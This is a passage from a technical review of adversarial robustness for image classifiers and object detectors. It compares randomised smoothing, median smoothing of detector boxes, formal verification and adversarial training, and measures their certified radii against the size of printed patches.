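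Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) study noise that is independent and identically distributed across colour values in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*. They prove that for *p* above 2, the largest ℓp radius this noise can certify shrinks at least as fast as 1/*d*^(1/2 − 1/*p*). For ℓ∞ this rate is 1/√*d*, the same as the one obtained by converting the Gaussian ℓ2 radius.

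Their proof uses a base classifier whose answer depends only on the sum of the image's *d* colour values. Independent noise largely cancels out in that sum, leaving a standard deviation of only σ√*d*, while an attacker who adds ε to every value shifts the sum by ε*d*. The shift exceeds the noise once ε is larger than about σ/√*d*, which is tiny for a large image. A certificate that holds for every base classifier must also hold for this one, so it cannot guarantee robustness to changes much larger than that in every value.

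Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, drop the assumption of independence. They show that if a noise distribution guarantees a fixed ℓp radius for every base classifier, with *p* above 2, its variance must grow with *d*, the number of colour values in the image, in at least 99% of those values. For ℓ∞, the variance must grow in proportion to *d*. They conclude that simply certifying an ℓ2 radius and dividing it by √*d* is almost the best that smoothing can do.

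None of this shrinks the Gaussian ℓ2 radius, and Kumar and colleagues explicitly exempt the ℓ2 case. The formula for the radius, σΦ⁻¹(*p*), does not contain the dimension *d*. In the cloud picture, only the noise along the line of the attacker's move matters, and Gaussian noise has the same standard deviation σ along every line, however many colour values the image has. The half a million values in the detector's images therefore do not explain why its radius is only 0.36.

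The two papers do bound the ℓ2 radius that other noise could certify. Kumar and colleagues give a tighter bound for a family of distributions that includes Gaussian, Laplace and uniform noise. With 100,000 unanimous votes, this bound limits the radius to about 12σ, while Gaussian noise certifies 3.81σ. Reaching 36 would still take a σ of about 2.9, almost three times the strongest noise in the ImageNet table.

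The bound from Blum and colleagues applies to noise of any shape. To certify a radius of 36 whenever the winning class leads by more than 50 percentage points, the defender needs root-mean-square noise of at least 1.8 per colour value. The bound weakens if the defender requires a certificate only for larger leads, and falls to 0.45 for a lead of 90 points. Neither paper's bounds apply to smoothing that hides parts of the image instead of adding noise to it.

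### Whether larger images help

Cohen and colleagues respond to the worry that a fixed radius means less in a larger image by arguing that larger images tolerate more noise, so the defender can raise σ and certify a larger radius. They add noise of σ = 0.5 to a photograph at 56 by 56 and at 224 by 224 pixels, and the content is much easier to recognise in the larger version.

Each pixel in the small version of the image corresponds to a block of 16 pixels in the large one, and averaging 16 independent noise values divides their standard deviation by 4. The large version at σ = 2 therefore contains at least as much usable information as the small version at σ = 0.5. If the base classifier can use that information, the certified radius becomes four times as large.

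A detector may tolerate more noise at higher resolution, but the ℓ2 size of a printed patch grows at the same rate. Suppose a detector tolerates noise of σ = 0.5 on a 416 by 416 image. Its certified radius is at most 1.9, while a patch covering 1% of the image has an ℓ2 size of 36. With four times the resolution in each direction, σ could rise to 2 and the radius to 7.6, but the patch's ℓ2 size would rise to 144. It is about 19 times the radius in both cases. Each noisy copy of the larger image also has 16 times as many pixels to process.

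The same reasoning weakens one conclusion of the dimension papers. Blum and colleagues argue that the noise needed for an ℓ∞ guarantee eventually drowns out the useful information in a high-dimensional image. The required σ grows with √*d*, which is proportional to the image's width in pixels. But if the extra pixels come from photographing the same scene in more detail, the σ that the image can tolerate may grow at the same rate. The certifiable ℓ∞ radius would then stay as small as it was at low resolution instead of shrinking further.

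Existing results suggest that classifiers obtain only part of the gain possible from averaging. Cohen and colleagues also tested CIFAR-10, which has 32 by 32 images in ten classes, and certified 22% of the images at a radius of 1.0, compared with 19% at a radius of 2.0 on ImageNet. The radius roughly doubled at similar certified accuracy, while the size of a patch covering 1% of the image grew sevenfold, from 2.8 to 19.4. This comparison probably understates the benefit of larger images, because ImageNet has 1,000 classes and is a much harder task. But even with the full benefit, the radius would grow only as fast as the size of the patch.

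### Recent attempts to gain radius or speed

Three recent methods are designed to improve the trade-off between accuracy and radius, or to reduce the computation needed for certification. All three still calculate the radius as σΦ⁻¹(*p*), so they need strong noise for a large radius.

*Dual Randomized Smoothing*, from December 2025, adjusts the noise level σ to each image. Some images remain recognisable under strong noise and could have a large radius, while others can be classified only under weak noise, so a single σ for every image is a compromise. However, Cohen and colleagues' theorem assumes a fixed σ. If σ depends on the image, an attacker might alter the image in a way that changes σ, and the proof would no longer hold.

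Sun and colleagues prove that the guarantee holds as long as the noise level σ stays constant within the certified radius. They ensure this by smoothing the choice of σ too. One smoothed model selects σ for the image, with a certified radius for that selection, and another classifies the image at that noise level. The final radius is the smaller of the two, and the error probabilities add up. On CIFAR-10, certification took 22.6 seconds per image, compared with 14.1 for standard smoothing.

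On ImageNet, with a choice between σ = 0.5 and σ = 1.0, the fine-tuned system had a clean accuracy of 74.0%. Its certified accuracy was 60.6% at radius 0.5, 48.0% at radius 1.0, 33.6% at radius 1.5 and 17.0% at radius 2.0. Sun and colleagues report relative gains of 9% to 17% at the three smaller radii over an earlier method with variable noise. In their table, however, the denoising system with σ fixed at 0.5 did slightly better at all three, and the same system with σ fixed at 1.0 did better at radius 2.0.

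The benefit is thus a single system that performs reasonably across the whole range, but the maximum radius does not increase. With the 10,000 noisy copies that Sun and colleagues use, the cap is about 3.2 at the stronger noise level, one sixth the size of a 1% patch on an ImageNet image. On CIFAR-10, a 1% patch is only about three pixels wide and has size 2.8, so the gap looks smaller, but Sun and colleagues certified a radius of 2.5 for only 3% of the images.

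*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, April 2026) reduces computation by replacing the thousands of noisy runs with a calculation. The method runs the network once on the clean image and measures how its internal features respond to very small changes in the input. It then treats that response as linear, works out how noise would spread the class scores, and draws 100,000 samples from a simple distribution that approximates the result. Drawing these samples takes little computation because it doesn't require running the network.

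Lin and colleagues' method certified an ImageNet image in 10.8 seconds on a data-centre graphics card, compared with 123.5 seconds for standard smoothing. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small hobby computer, the time for a CIFAR-10 image with a compact network fell from 691 seconds to 1.4. At σ = 0.5 on ImageNet, they also reported higher clean accuracy (67.0%, against 56.5% for standard smoothing with a noise-trained network) and higher certified accuracy at radius 1.0 (46.5% against 34.6%). That radius is the largest in this comparison, and it is about a nineteenth of the ℓ2 size of the 1% patch.

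The guarantee depends on how well the calculation matches the real vote, and the match may be poor. The linear approximation is accurate for small changes, but noise with σ = 0.5 on a 224 by 224 image has a typical ℓ2 size of 194, ten times that of the patch. Lin and colleagues prove a bound on the error from using the simpler distribution, provided the class scores vary little under noise, but their theorem doesn't bound the error from the linear approximation.

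The new method uses networks trained without noise. When Lin and colleagues applied standard smoothing to such networks, clean accuracy on ImageNet was 0.4%, since the networks almost never recognised the noisy copies. If the real majority vote is almost always wrong, a certificate that 67% of the answers are right cannot apply to that vote. Until someone checks the method's radii against votes on real noisy copies, it seems safer to treat them as estimates.

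*RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, June 2026) speeds up smoothing in another way. It runs standard smoothing on the training images in advance and trains a second network, the estimator, to predict the resulting vote shares from the clean image. At run time, one pass through the estimator replaces 10,000 noisy runs. To avoid certifying too much, the method compares the estimator's predictions with sampled votes on a separate set of calibration images and subtracts a safety margin from every later prediction.

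On four small-image datasets, the share of images that the method classified correctly and certified with a radius above zero was within 0.84 percentage points of the share for standard smoothing. The preparation takes so much computation that the method saves computation overall only after 50,000 to 100,000 images. A surveillance camera would record that many within hours.

Park and colleagues use a σ of 0.25 or 0.10, so their radii are even smaller than those in the ImageNet experiments. With their settings, the sampling method that the estimator approximates could certify a radius of at most 0.91 or 0.36, respectively. Their main comparison uses a confidence level of only 75%, so up to one radius in four may be too large, whereas Cohen and colleagues accept one in a thousand. Park and colleagues also tested stricter levels, up to 99%.

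A more serious weakness for security is that the safety margin is valid only if run-time images come from the same distribution as the calibration images. Park and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest recalibrating when conditions change. Recalibration may deal with a change of season or a new camera position, but an attacker can deliberately choose an image that the estimator gets wrong. In standard smoothing, the confidence level depends only on the random noise the defender adds, so it holds for any image, including one an attacker has prepared.

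The certificate also applies to the smoothed classifier, but the answer at run time comes from the estimator, an ordinary network that processes the image once without noise. A perturbation inside the certified radius might therefore change the estimator's answer, even though it cannot change the smoothed classifier's.

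## Randomised smoothing applied to an object detector

A smoothed classifier takes a vote over noisy copies of an image. Voting does not work for box coordinates, because two noisy copies rarely give exactly the same numbers. Chiang and colleagues therefore treat detection as regression, which means predicting numbers instead of classes. They wrap the whole detector, including non-maximum suppression, in a function that takes an image and returns a list of numbers. They then smooth each number separately, which does not require retraining the detector.

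### Why averaging gives weak bounds

Averaging the 2,000 values for the left edge of a box gives only a loose guarantee, because the bound depends on the lowest and highest values the coordinate could take. Suppose an image is 416 pixels wide and every noisy copy puts the left edge at pixel 208. At the published settings, with noise of σ = 0.25 and a radius of 0.36, the formula for the mean guarantees only that the smoothed edge stays between pixels 31 and 385.

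Agreement among the copies doesn't strengthen the guarantee, because the formula uses only their mean. A mean of 208 could come from half the copies putting the edge at pixel 0 and the other half at pixel 416. An attacker who changed those proportions could move the mean a long way, so the guarantee has to allow for that case.

The mean can also produce a box that the detector never returned. If 60% of the copies give one box and 40% give another, the mean lies between the two. The median, the middle value after sorting, gives the first box.

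### Percentiles in place of the mean

The guarantee for the median comes from turning a coordinate into a yes-or-no question, such as whether the left edge lies to the left of pixel 215. The detector's output on each noisy copy then counts as a "yes" or a "no", so the classifier theorem applies. A perturbation of ℓ2 size ε can shift the share of "yes" answers by at most ε/σ standard deviations on the bell curve.

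With ε = 0.36 and σ = 0.25, the largest shift is 1.44 standard deviations, which is just enough to lower a share of 92.5% to 50%. If 92.5% of the copies put the edge to the left of pixel 215, at least half of them still do so after the attack, and the median stays on that side. The same argument in the other direction uses the 7.5th percentile. In general, the median after any attack of size ε lies between these two percentiles of the values from the unattacked image:

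lower percentile = Φ(−ε/σ), upper percentile = Φ(ε/σ)

Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability and is the inverse of Φ⁻¹. If the detector places the edge at pixel 208 in every copy, both percentiles are 208 and the median can't move. If the noise makes the edge's position follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4 pixels, the median can move by at most 5.8 pixels either way.

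Chiang and colleagues estimate the percentiles from 2,000 noisy copies and require 99.999% confidence in each bound. To allow for sampling error, they must take the bounds from roughly the 100th lowest and 100th highest values, which lie outside the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles.

A larger radius widens the bounds further. At these settings, sampling limits the radius to about 0.63, where the bounds reach the lowest and highest values in the sample. The loud patch covering 1% of the image has an ℓ2 size of 36, which is 57 times that limit.

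### Matching boxes between noisy copies

Percentiles make sense only if the numbers being compared describe the same object, but the order and number of boxes vary between noisy copies. Suppose the detector finds three cars in most copies but also reports a false box at the top of the list in some of them. Every car then moves down one place in those copies, so the second box in the list is not the same car in every copy.

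Chiang and colleagues reduce this problem by sorting and binning the boxes. They sort by either objectness score or the position of the box centres, and position worked better in most cases. They bin by class label, by location in a three-by-three grid, or by both. Binning by label prevents a dog that the detector finds in only some copies from changing the order of the cars. With location bins, a box near a grid line may still move to another bin when the noise changes.

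If a noisy copy has fewer boxes than there are places in the list, the method fills the empty places with infinity. If a place is empty in more than about 100 of the 2,000 copies, the upper bound on its coordinates is infinite, and the certificate cannot exclude the box disappearing. The method can therefore rule out a hiding attack of size 0.36 only if the detector finds a person, in the same place in the list, in about 95% of the copies.

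The method treats the class label as a fifth number alongside the four coordinates. It certifies the label only if the label's lower and upper bounds are identical.

### Checking the worst possible box

Once each coordinate has a certified range, the method finds the box within those ranges that overlaps the true box least. If the left edge could pass the right edge, or the top could pass the bottom, the worst overlap is zero. Otherwise, the worst box has each coordinate at one end of its range. With four coordinates, this leaves 16 possible boxes, so the method calculates the IoU of each and takes the smallest. It counts the detection as certifiably correct if that IoU exceeds 0.5.

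Suppose a person's true box is 40 by 100 pixels and the median box matches it exactly. With a jitter of 4 pixels, every edge can move by 5.8 pixels. In the worst case the box shrinks on all four sides, which gives an IoU of 0.63, and the detection passes. With a jitter of 6 pixels, every edge can move by 8.6 pixels, the worst IoU is 0.47, and the detection fails. A small difference in how steady the detector is under noise can therefore decide whether an object is certified. Narrow boxes, such as those around distant pedestrians, leave the least room for movement.

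### What the smoothed detector achieved

Chiang and colleagues tested the method on 5,000 images from COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. They mainly used the detector YOLOv3 with a denoiser in front of it. The certified AP@50 in the table is a lower limit on average precision under any perturbation smaller than 0.36.

| Detector | AP@50 without smoothing | AP@50 with smoothing | Certified AP@50 |
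|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 48.66% | 31.93% | 4.21% |
| YOLOv3, no denoiser | 48.66% | 9.49% | 0.44% |
| Mask R-CNN | 51.28% | 30.53% | 1.67% |
| Faster R-CNN | 50.47% | 29.89% | 1.54% |

Smoothing lowers YOLOv3's average precision by about a third even without an attack. Most of the remaining precision depends on the denoiser. It also depends on matching the boxes well. Without bins, and with boxes sorted by objectness, AP@50 was 17.60% and certified AP@50 was 1.24%. The two R-CNN detectors were better than YOLOv3 on ordinary images but had less than half its certified AP, so a more accurate base detector doesn't necessarily give better certificates.

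The figures for the smoothed detectors somewhat understate their performance. Chiang and colleagues could evaluate precision and recall at only five objectness thresholds, and they summed the area under the resulting steps, which is less than the area under the full curve.

Certified AP is also a strict measure for a defender who worries only about hiding attacks, because it penalises the detector for every extra box that a perturbation might create. Certified recall, the share of real objects that the detector provably still finds, is closer to what that defender needs. At an objectness threshold of 0.2, the smoothed YOLOv3 found 34.2% of the objects in unaltered images, but even its certified recall was only 15.0%.

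The next table shows how the guarantee weakens as the radius grows. It uses the first 500 images and a stricter objectness threshold of 0.8. Without an attack, the smoothed detector had a precision of 89.30% and a recall of 16.07% at that threshold.

| Radius | Percentiles that bound the median | Certified precision | Certified recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 34th and 66th | 63.13% | 13.46% |
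| 0.25 | 16th and 84th | 41.39% | 10.79% |
| 0.36 | 7.5th and 92.5th | 28.86% | 9.10% |
| 0.50 | 2.3rd and 97.7th | 15.82% | 6.78% |

Precision falls faster than recall because the number of boxes an attacker could create rises quickly with the radius. Chiang and colleagues judged the certified results far below what real applications require and accepted that the radius was also too small.

### Two thousand passes per frame

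If one pass through the detector takes 10 milliseconds, 2,000 passes in sequence take 20 seconds. A car at 50 km/h covers about 280 metres in that time. The denoiser would add to the delay.

The passes don't depend on each other, so they can run in parallel. With 2,000 processors, a frame could take little more than 10 milliseconds. But the total work stays the same, and a camera that delivers ten frames a second would need 200 processors running constantly. A single graphics card is usually more efficient when it processes many copies together rather than one at a time, but even a tenfold gain would leave two seconds per frame.

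Using fewer copies saves computation but makes the certificate easier to lose. At σ = 0.25 and 99.999% confidence, certifying a radius of 0.36 requires at least 148 copies, which would take about 1.5 seconds to process one at a time. The bounds would then be the lowest and highest of the 148 values, so the certificate would be lost if the detector missed the person in even one copy. With 2,000 copies, the method tolerates about 100 such misses.

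Calculating only the median, without a certificate, takes one second with 100 copies. The result is less stable because the median of such a small sample can easily fall anywhere between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the true distribution.

### Whether the certificate understates robustness

The smoothed detector may be more robust than its certificate shows. Chiang and colleagues attacked their best version with DAG, which targets the classification stage of a detector, using perturbations within the certified radius. Recall fell by only 1.1%, and they concluded that their bound was probably quite loose.

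The method gives a reason to expect this, because it calculates the worst case for each coordinate separately and combines the four worst values in one box, although there may be no single perturbation that produces all four. However, the attack was modest. It took 20 steps and estimated the direction of each from five noisy copies, while the detector used 2,000. A stronger attack might well have done more damage.

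However, this disagreement concerns only perturbations of size 0.36 or less, so it is irrelevant to a patch 100 times as large. The smoothed detector might still withstand patches without a certificate, but only adaptive patch attacks could test that. There is some reason to doubt it, since a denoiser trained to remove random noise will probably leave a large, high-contrast print intact.

### Later certificates for detectors

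Work since 2020 has mostly moved from smoothing to formal verification, which analyses the network's calculations directly. *Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024) studies a detector that finds a runway from an approaching aircraft. The method starts from a range for every colour value and calculates the resulting range for each box coordinate. It then finds the lowest possible IoU within those ranges by checking the extreme boxes, much as median smoothing does. The guarantee is certain, with no sampling error, and the detector runs at its normal speed.

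The certified changes are tiny, though. On 40 synthetic runway images, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues certified 97.2% of the boxes when each colour value could change by up to 0.0004, 75.0% at 0.0006 and 27.8% at 0.0008. A change of 0.0008 is about a fifth of one step on the 256-step scale of an image file, and a change of 0.5 from a patch would be more than 600 times larger. The bounds weaken because the calculated ranges tend to widen as they pass through the network. With the simplest way of calculating the ranges, the method certified no boxes.

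The runway network has only three convolutional layers and returns exactly one box, so it needs no non-maximum suppression. *Formal Verification of Object Detection* (Raviv, Elboher and colleagues, 2024) also applies formal verification to detectors. According to Liu, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline*, neither approach handles non-maximum suppression or scales to detectors used in practice. They estimate that even basic range calculations for a YOLO network on 640 by 640 pixel images could need more than 5,000 gigabytes of memory. Lébé and colleagues describe a more advanced certified runway detector from 2025, based on a modified YOLOv2, but it works on image crops of only 128 by 128 pixels.

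Liu and colleagues cover full-size detectors, up to YOLO11. They run the detector on random perturbations of an image, estimate the range of its outputs and use an optimisation solver to check that non-maximum suppression keeps the object for every output in that range. The method needs 37,000 samples per image, which takes about six minutes at 10 milliseconds each, but a developer can run it before deployment.

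This method gives a weaker kind of guarantee. With 98% confidence, at most 2% of random perturbations within the budget make the object disappear, but an attacker can search for the ones that do. Liu and colleagues compared their lower limits on IoU with the results of an actual attack at the same budget, and the two differed by 0.42 to 0.53 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. They used budgets of only 1/255 and 2/255 per colour value because at larger budgets the networks became so fragile that a few random samples were enough to find a failure.

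*COMMIT* (2024) keeps median smoothing but changes the threat model. It certifies a minimum IoU for systems that combine a camera with a laser scanner, under transformations such as rotation whose parameter stays within a limited range. The certificate can cover large changes in pixel values, but only those produced by the chosen transformation, which do not include a printed pattern.

Recent work reports robustness at the largest ℓ2 budgets without certifying it. Lébé and colleagues build a detector called LipSSD from layers that limit how much a change in the input can change the output. On KITTI, a set of driving scenes, they attacked it with perturbations of ℓ2 size 3 designed to make it miss objects. LipSSD's average precision fell from 76.8% on unaltered images to 64.9%, while that of an ordinary detector of the same type fell from 79.8% to 1.6%. Training LipSSD took about twice as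 long, but detection was no slower.

Such layers can provide certificates for classifiers, but LipSSD leaves the part that predicts box coordinates unconstrained, and nobody has yet derived a certificate for a detector of this kind. In July 2026, Lébé and colleagues described certified defences for detectors as still at an early stage. Their images of driving scenes measure 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. At that size, a patch that strongly changes the pixel values in 1% of the image has an ℓ2 size of 89, about 30 times the budget in their test.

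## Adversarial training with small perturbations, and what happens when they grow

Adversarial training does all its extra work before the model is in use, by minimising the error on the most damaging altered version of each training image. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write this as a min-max objective:

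min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of *L*(*f*(*x* + δ), *y*) ]

Here *x* is a training image, *y* is its correct label, *f* is the network with weights θ, and δ is the perturbation. The loss *L* grows as the network's answer gets worse. The inner maximum is the worst loss an attacker could cause within the budget, which Bartoldson and colleagues set at 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. The outer minimum selects the weights that make this worst loss, averaged over the training images, as small as possible.

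### How training finds a damaging perturbation

Nobody can calculate the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so the training algorithm approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD):

1. Start from a random perturbation within the budget.
2. Run the network on the altered image and calculate the loss (the forward pass).
3. Work backwards through the network to find out, for each colour value, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss (the backward pass).
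4. Move every colour value by a fixed step, here 2/255, in the direction that raises the loss.
5. Cut any change larger than 8/255 back to 8/255. This is the projection.

The algorithm repeats steps 2 to 5, usually ten times, and then updates the network's weights using the altered image and its correct label.

Suppose the random start raises one colour value by 3/255, and the loss keeps growing as that value rises. The first two steps increase the change to 5/255 and then 7/255. The third would make it 9/255, so the projection returns it to 8/255. Ten steps of 2/255 add up to 20/255, which is enough to cross the permitted range from −8/255 to 8/255.

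PGD can miss the worst perturbation because it only follows the local slope of the loss from one starting point. A model can therefore withstand the attack used in training and fail against a better one. Researchers usually test classifiers with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that includes improved versions of PGD.

### The cost in training and in use

Each attack step adds a forward and a backward pass to every weight update, so ten steps bring the total to eleven pairs of passes instead of one. Bartoldson and colleagues put the actual compute at nine times that of an ordinary update. The figure is probably below eleven because an attack step needs gradients only for the image, not for the weights.

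Training with fewer attack steps avoids most of this computation, but it fails at large budgets. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives results for CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. At a budget of 8/255, a single-step method reached 22.68% accuracy under AutoAttack, close to the 23.78% of ten-step training. At 32/255, the single-step method scored zero and ten-step training scored 4.13%.

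Adversarial training does not slow down a network at run time, whereas randomised smoothing does. A developer who chooses a larger network to gain robustness will need more computation to run it, as with any larger network.

### The best results at 8/255

Most of this research uses CIFAR-10, where the best ordinary classifiers get almost 100% of test images right. Under AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 8/255, the best robust classifier before 2024 got 71% right, and Bartoldson and colleagues raised this to 74%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists their model first on RobustBench, the standard public leaderboard. *VanillaBench* (2026) uses 98 RobustBench models for this perturbation size, the newest from 2024.

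CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training photographs, so to gain those three points, Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best model on 300 million synthetic ones, using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Part of the gain came from using computation more efficiently. One of their models beat the earlier record by a point with the same amount of training computation and a network a third of the size.

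Smaller networks trained without synthetic data lose clean accuracy when they are trained to be robust. *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports 81.11% clean accuracy and 50.09% AutoAttack accuracy for AWP, a 2020 training method that researchers still use as a baseline. On CIFAR-100, AWP's accuracy is 54.10% on clean images and 25.16% under attack.

### Why clean accuracy falls as the budget grows

In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) used four existing methods to train the same kind of small network with perturbation bounds of 8/255 and 16/255. PGD-AT is the plain min-max method. TRADES balances accuracy on clean images against agreement between the network's predictions on the clean and altered versions. AWP also perturbs the network's weights during training, and FAT stops each attack early at first and lets it grow stronger as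 training proceeds. All figures are percentages of CIFAR-10 test images.

| Method | Training budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack at 8/255 | Accuracy under attack at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 8/255 | 81.12 | 48.58 | 15.77 |
| PGD-AT | 16/255 | 64.93 | 46.21 | 26.73 |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 80.53 | 49.42 | 19.27 |
| TRADES | 16/255 | 75.30 | 35.12 | 10.10 |
| AWP | 8/255 | 80.47 | 49.87 | 19.66 |
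| AWP | 16/255 | 71.63 | 40.55 | 15.92 |
| FAT | 8/255 | 84.36 | 48.14 | 15.18 |
| FAT | 16/255 | 75.27 | 47.34 | 22.93 |

Clean accuracy fell by 5 to 16 points. With TRADES and AWP, training at 16/255 even made the network less robust to perturbations of that size.

Researchers offer three explanations for the loss: accuracy and robustness conflict, the training set is too small, or the network is. Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling law, a formula fitted to many training runs, has a term for each:

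loss = *A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*D*^*b* + *E*

*N* is the number of weights in the network and *D* is the number of training images. A larger network shrinks the first term, more images shrink the second, and neither changes *E*. The loss in this formula combines errors on clean and altered images, so it measures clean accuracy only indirectly.

The case for a conflict starts from a simple model by Tsipras and colleagues, which Addepalli and colleagues build on. In this model, a classifier separates two classes using one strong clue and 1,000 weak ones. The strong clue is +1 or −1 and matches the class 90% of the time. Each weak clue is a noisy number with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 0.1 for one class and −0.1 for the other. A single weak clue is almost useless, but the mean of all 1,000 identifies the class 99.9% of the time.

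An attacker who can shift every number by 0.2 can reverse the weak clues, making a classifier that relies on them wrong 99.9% of the time. The same shift is too small to turn the strong clue from +1 into −1. A robust classifier therefore has to ignore the weak clues, which limits its accuracy to 90%, even with more data or a larger network.

Real images may not work this way, but a conflict does arise once a perturbation changes what a person sees. Addepalli and colleagues show a photograph of a frog that looks partly like a deer after an attack at 16/255. Standard adversarial training still teaches the network to answer "frog", and they blame such examples for the large drop in clean accuracy. They also found that low-contrast images reach this point at smaller budgets than high-contrast ones.

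Researchers had treated perturbations of 8/255 as too faint to change what anyone sees in a CIFAR-10 image. Bartoldson and colleagues later showed people altered images that had fooled their best model, and estimated from the answers that about 10% of all images attacked at 8/255 no longer fit their original label. Their scaling law independently predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. The study with people was small and the prediction extends far beyond the models they trained, so the close match between the two results may be partly luck.

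Good evidence also suggests that small networks are part of the problem. When Addepalli and colleagues replaced ResNet-18 with the much larger WideResNet-34-10, AWP's clean accuracy rose from 80.47% to 85.36% and its AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255 rose from 49.87% to 56.17%. If the conflict alone set the limit, a larger network should not have improved both. The larger network also trained longer, which may account for some of the gain. At 16/255, accuracy under attack rose only from 19.23% to 23.11%.

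Data and network size have to grow together, in proportions that depend on the quality of the data. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million synthetic images. With good synthetic images, their formula implies that a developer with 100 times more computation should make the network about 13 times larger and use about 7 times more images. With the crudest images, it implies a network about 29 times larger and about 3.5 times more images, because the network learns little from additional poor images.

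At 8/255, about 16 of the 26 points between the best robust accuracy and 100% look recoverable in principle, but the computation required is impractical. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, a billion times more than their best model used, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest graphics processors of 2024. As the perturbation budget grows, the conflict accounts for more of the loss, and more computation cannot remove it.

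### Training at larger budgets

Adversarial training gives poor results for perturbations larger than 16/255. For ten-step training on CIFAR-10, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* reports AutoAttack accuracies of 46.95% at 8/255, 33.30% at 12/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255, the last of which is close to the 10% a model would score by giving the same answer for every image.

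Addepalli and colleagues exclude perturbations of 32/255 from their goals because attacks of that size often change what a person sees. They aim for 16/255, where some altered images still look like the original and others do not. Ideally, the network would keep its answer for the first kind of image and change it for the second. People can't label every altered image during training, so the researchers build two kinds of attack, each meant to produce one of these kinds of image.

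Training begins with perturbations of a quarter of the full budget, which later grow steadily. Up to 12/255 the method is ordinary adversarial training. Above that, it alternates between the two attacks:

- One attack raises the loss while keeping the image similar to the original according to LPIPS, a measure of visual similarity that agrees fairly well with human judgement. The network learns to give these images the same answer as the original.
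- The other is a normal PGD attack, which tends to introduce features of another class when the network is already robust. The network learns a blend of its answer for the original image and its answer for a more strongly altered version. For the frog that looks partly like a deer, it may therefore give "deer" some weight.

With ResNet-18, this method had a clean accuracy of 80.24%, against 80.47% for AWP. AutoAttack accuracy was higher than with AWP, rising from 49.87% to 50.88% at 8/255 and from 19.23% to 22.05% at 16/255. With the larger network, it rose from 23.11% to 26.57% at 16/255. Training took about as long as with AWP, a little over seven hours on one graphics card for ResNet-18.

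The new method improves the balance between clean and robust accuracy, but it does not produce the most robust network at 16/255. Against the strong gradient-based attack in the table, plain PGD-AT trained at 16/255 scored 26.73%, while the new method scored 22.73% with the same small network. PGD-AT's clean accuracy, however, was about 15 points lower. Addepalli and colleagues would add that some of PGD-AT's four-point lead comes from wrongly keeping the old label on images that now show something else. Their main test at 16/255 therefore uses attacks that search by trial and error, which mostly leave the subject of the image recognisable. On this test, the new method scored 29.56% and AWP scored 27.20%.

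Extending the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 required giving up the rule that the label never changes within the budget. A patch that changes colour values by 0.5 exceeds 16/255 by a factor of about eight. If training allowed such changes everywhere in the image, it would include the attack that turns every picture into the same grey, and the network could learn nothing from the correct label. Enlarging the budget therefore cannot make whole-image training cover patches, whatever the size of the network or dataset.

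### Perturbations of a different shape

Robustness learned in one norm only partly carries over to others. Addepalli and colleagues trained their larger network on ℓ∞ perturbations and tested it in three other norms. Its accuracy was 85.32% on clean images and 58.04% under the ℓ∞ attack at 8/255. In the ℓ2 norm, its accuracy was 64.08% at a budget of 0.5 and 34.54% at a budget of 1.

Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 size of 1.74. The ℓ2 attack with a budget of 1 was smaller than perturbations the network had learned to resist, yet it did more damage because it could concentrate the change. In another test, where the attacker could change only seven of the 1,024 pixels but by any amount, accuracy was 44.40%, and 39.09% with AWP. These scattered pixels are not a patch, but the results fit the earlier calculation that whole-image training lacks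 concentrated perturbations rather than large ones.

### Adversarial training of detectors

The min-max objective also works for detectors if the loss measures detection errors. That loss adds up errors in class labels, box positions and, in many designs, objectness scores. An attack can increase any of these errors, so the developer has to decide which attack to train on.

Haichao Zhang and Jianyu Wang published one of the first methods for adversarially training object detectors in 2019. They treated detection as several tasks learned together and trained on attacks against the class labels and the box positions. Lébé and colleagues reran this method in 2026 on SSD, a one-stage detector, using Pascal VOC, a photograph dataset with 20 object classes. They trained with an ℓ2 budget of 1, which, spread evenly over a 300 by 300 pixel image, changes each colour value by half a grey level.

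Even this tiny budget reduced the detector's AP@50 on clean images, averaged over the classes, from 78.7% to 46.6% with a setup close to the original. It recovered to 64.1% when Lébé and colleagues changed the optimiser and removed batch normalisation, a common component that rescales signals inside the network. More than half of the loss therefore came from the training setup, and older figures may overstate how much clean accuracy robust detectors lose.

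Lébé and colleagues asked whether changing the network's design could add to this protection. LipSSD keeps the Lipschitz constant of almost every layer at 1. This constant is the largest factor by which a layer, or a whole network, can magnify a difference between two inputs. The constants of successive layers multiply, so ten layers that each double a difference could magnify it 1,024 times. LipSSD also keeps its layers from shrinking signals much, because a network that flattens all differences learns poorly. A variant, SLipSSD, loosens the limit to gain clean accuracy.

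LipSSD and SLipSSD don't need attacked images in training, so they don't depend on a choice of attack. On Pascal VOC, both lost a lot of clean accuracy compared with the ordinary SSD but did better under a hiding attack with an ℓ2 budget of 3. LipSSD scored 56.6% on clean images and 37.4% under attack, SLipSSD scored 65.1% and 19.5%, and the ordinary SSD scored 78.7% and 2.2%.

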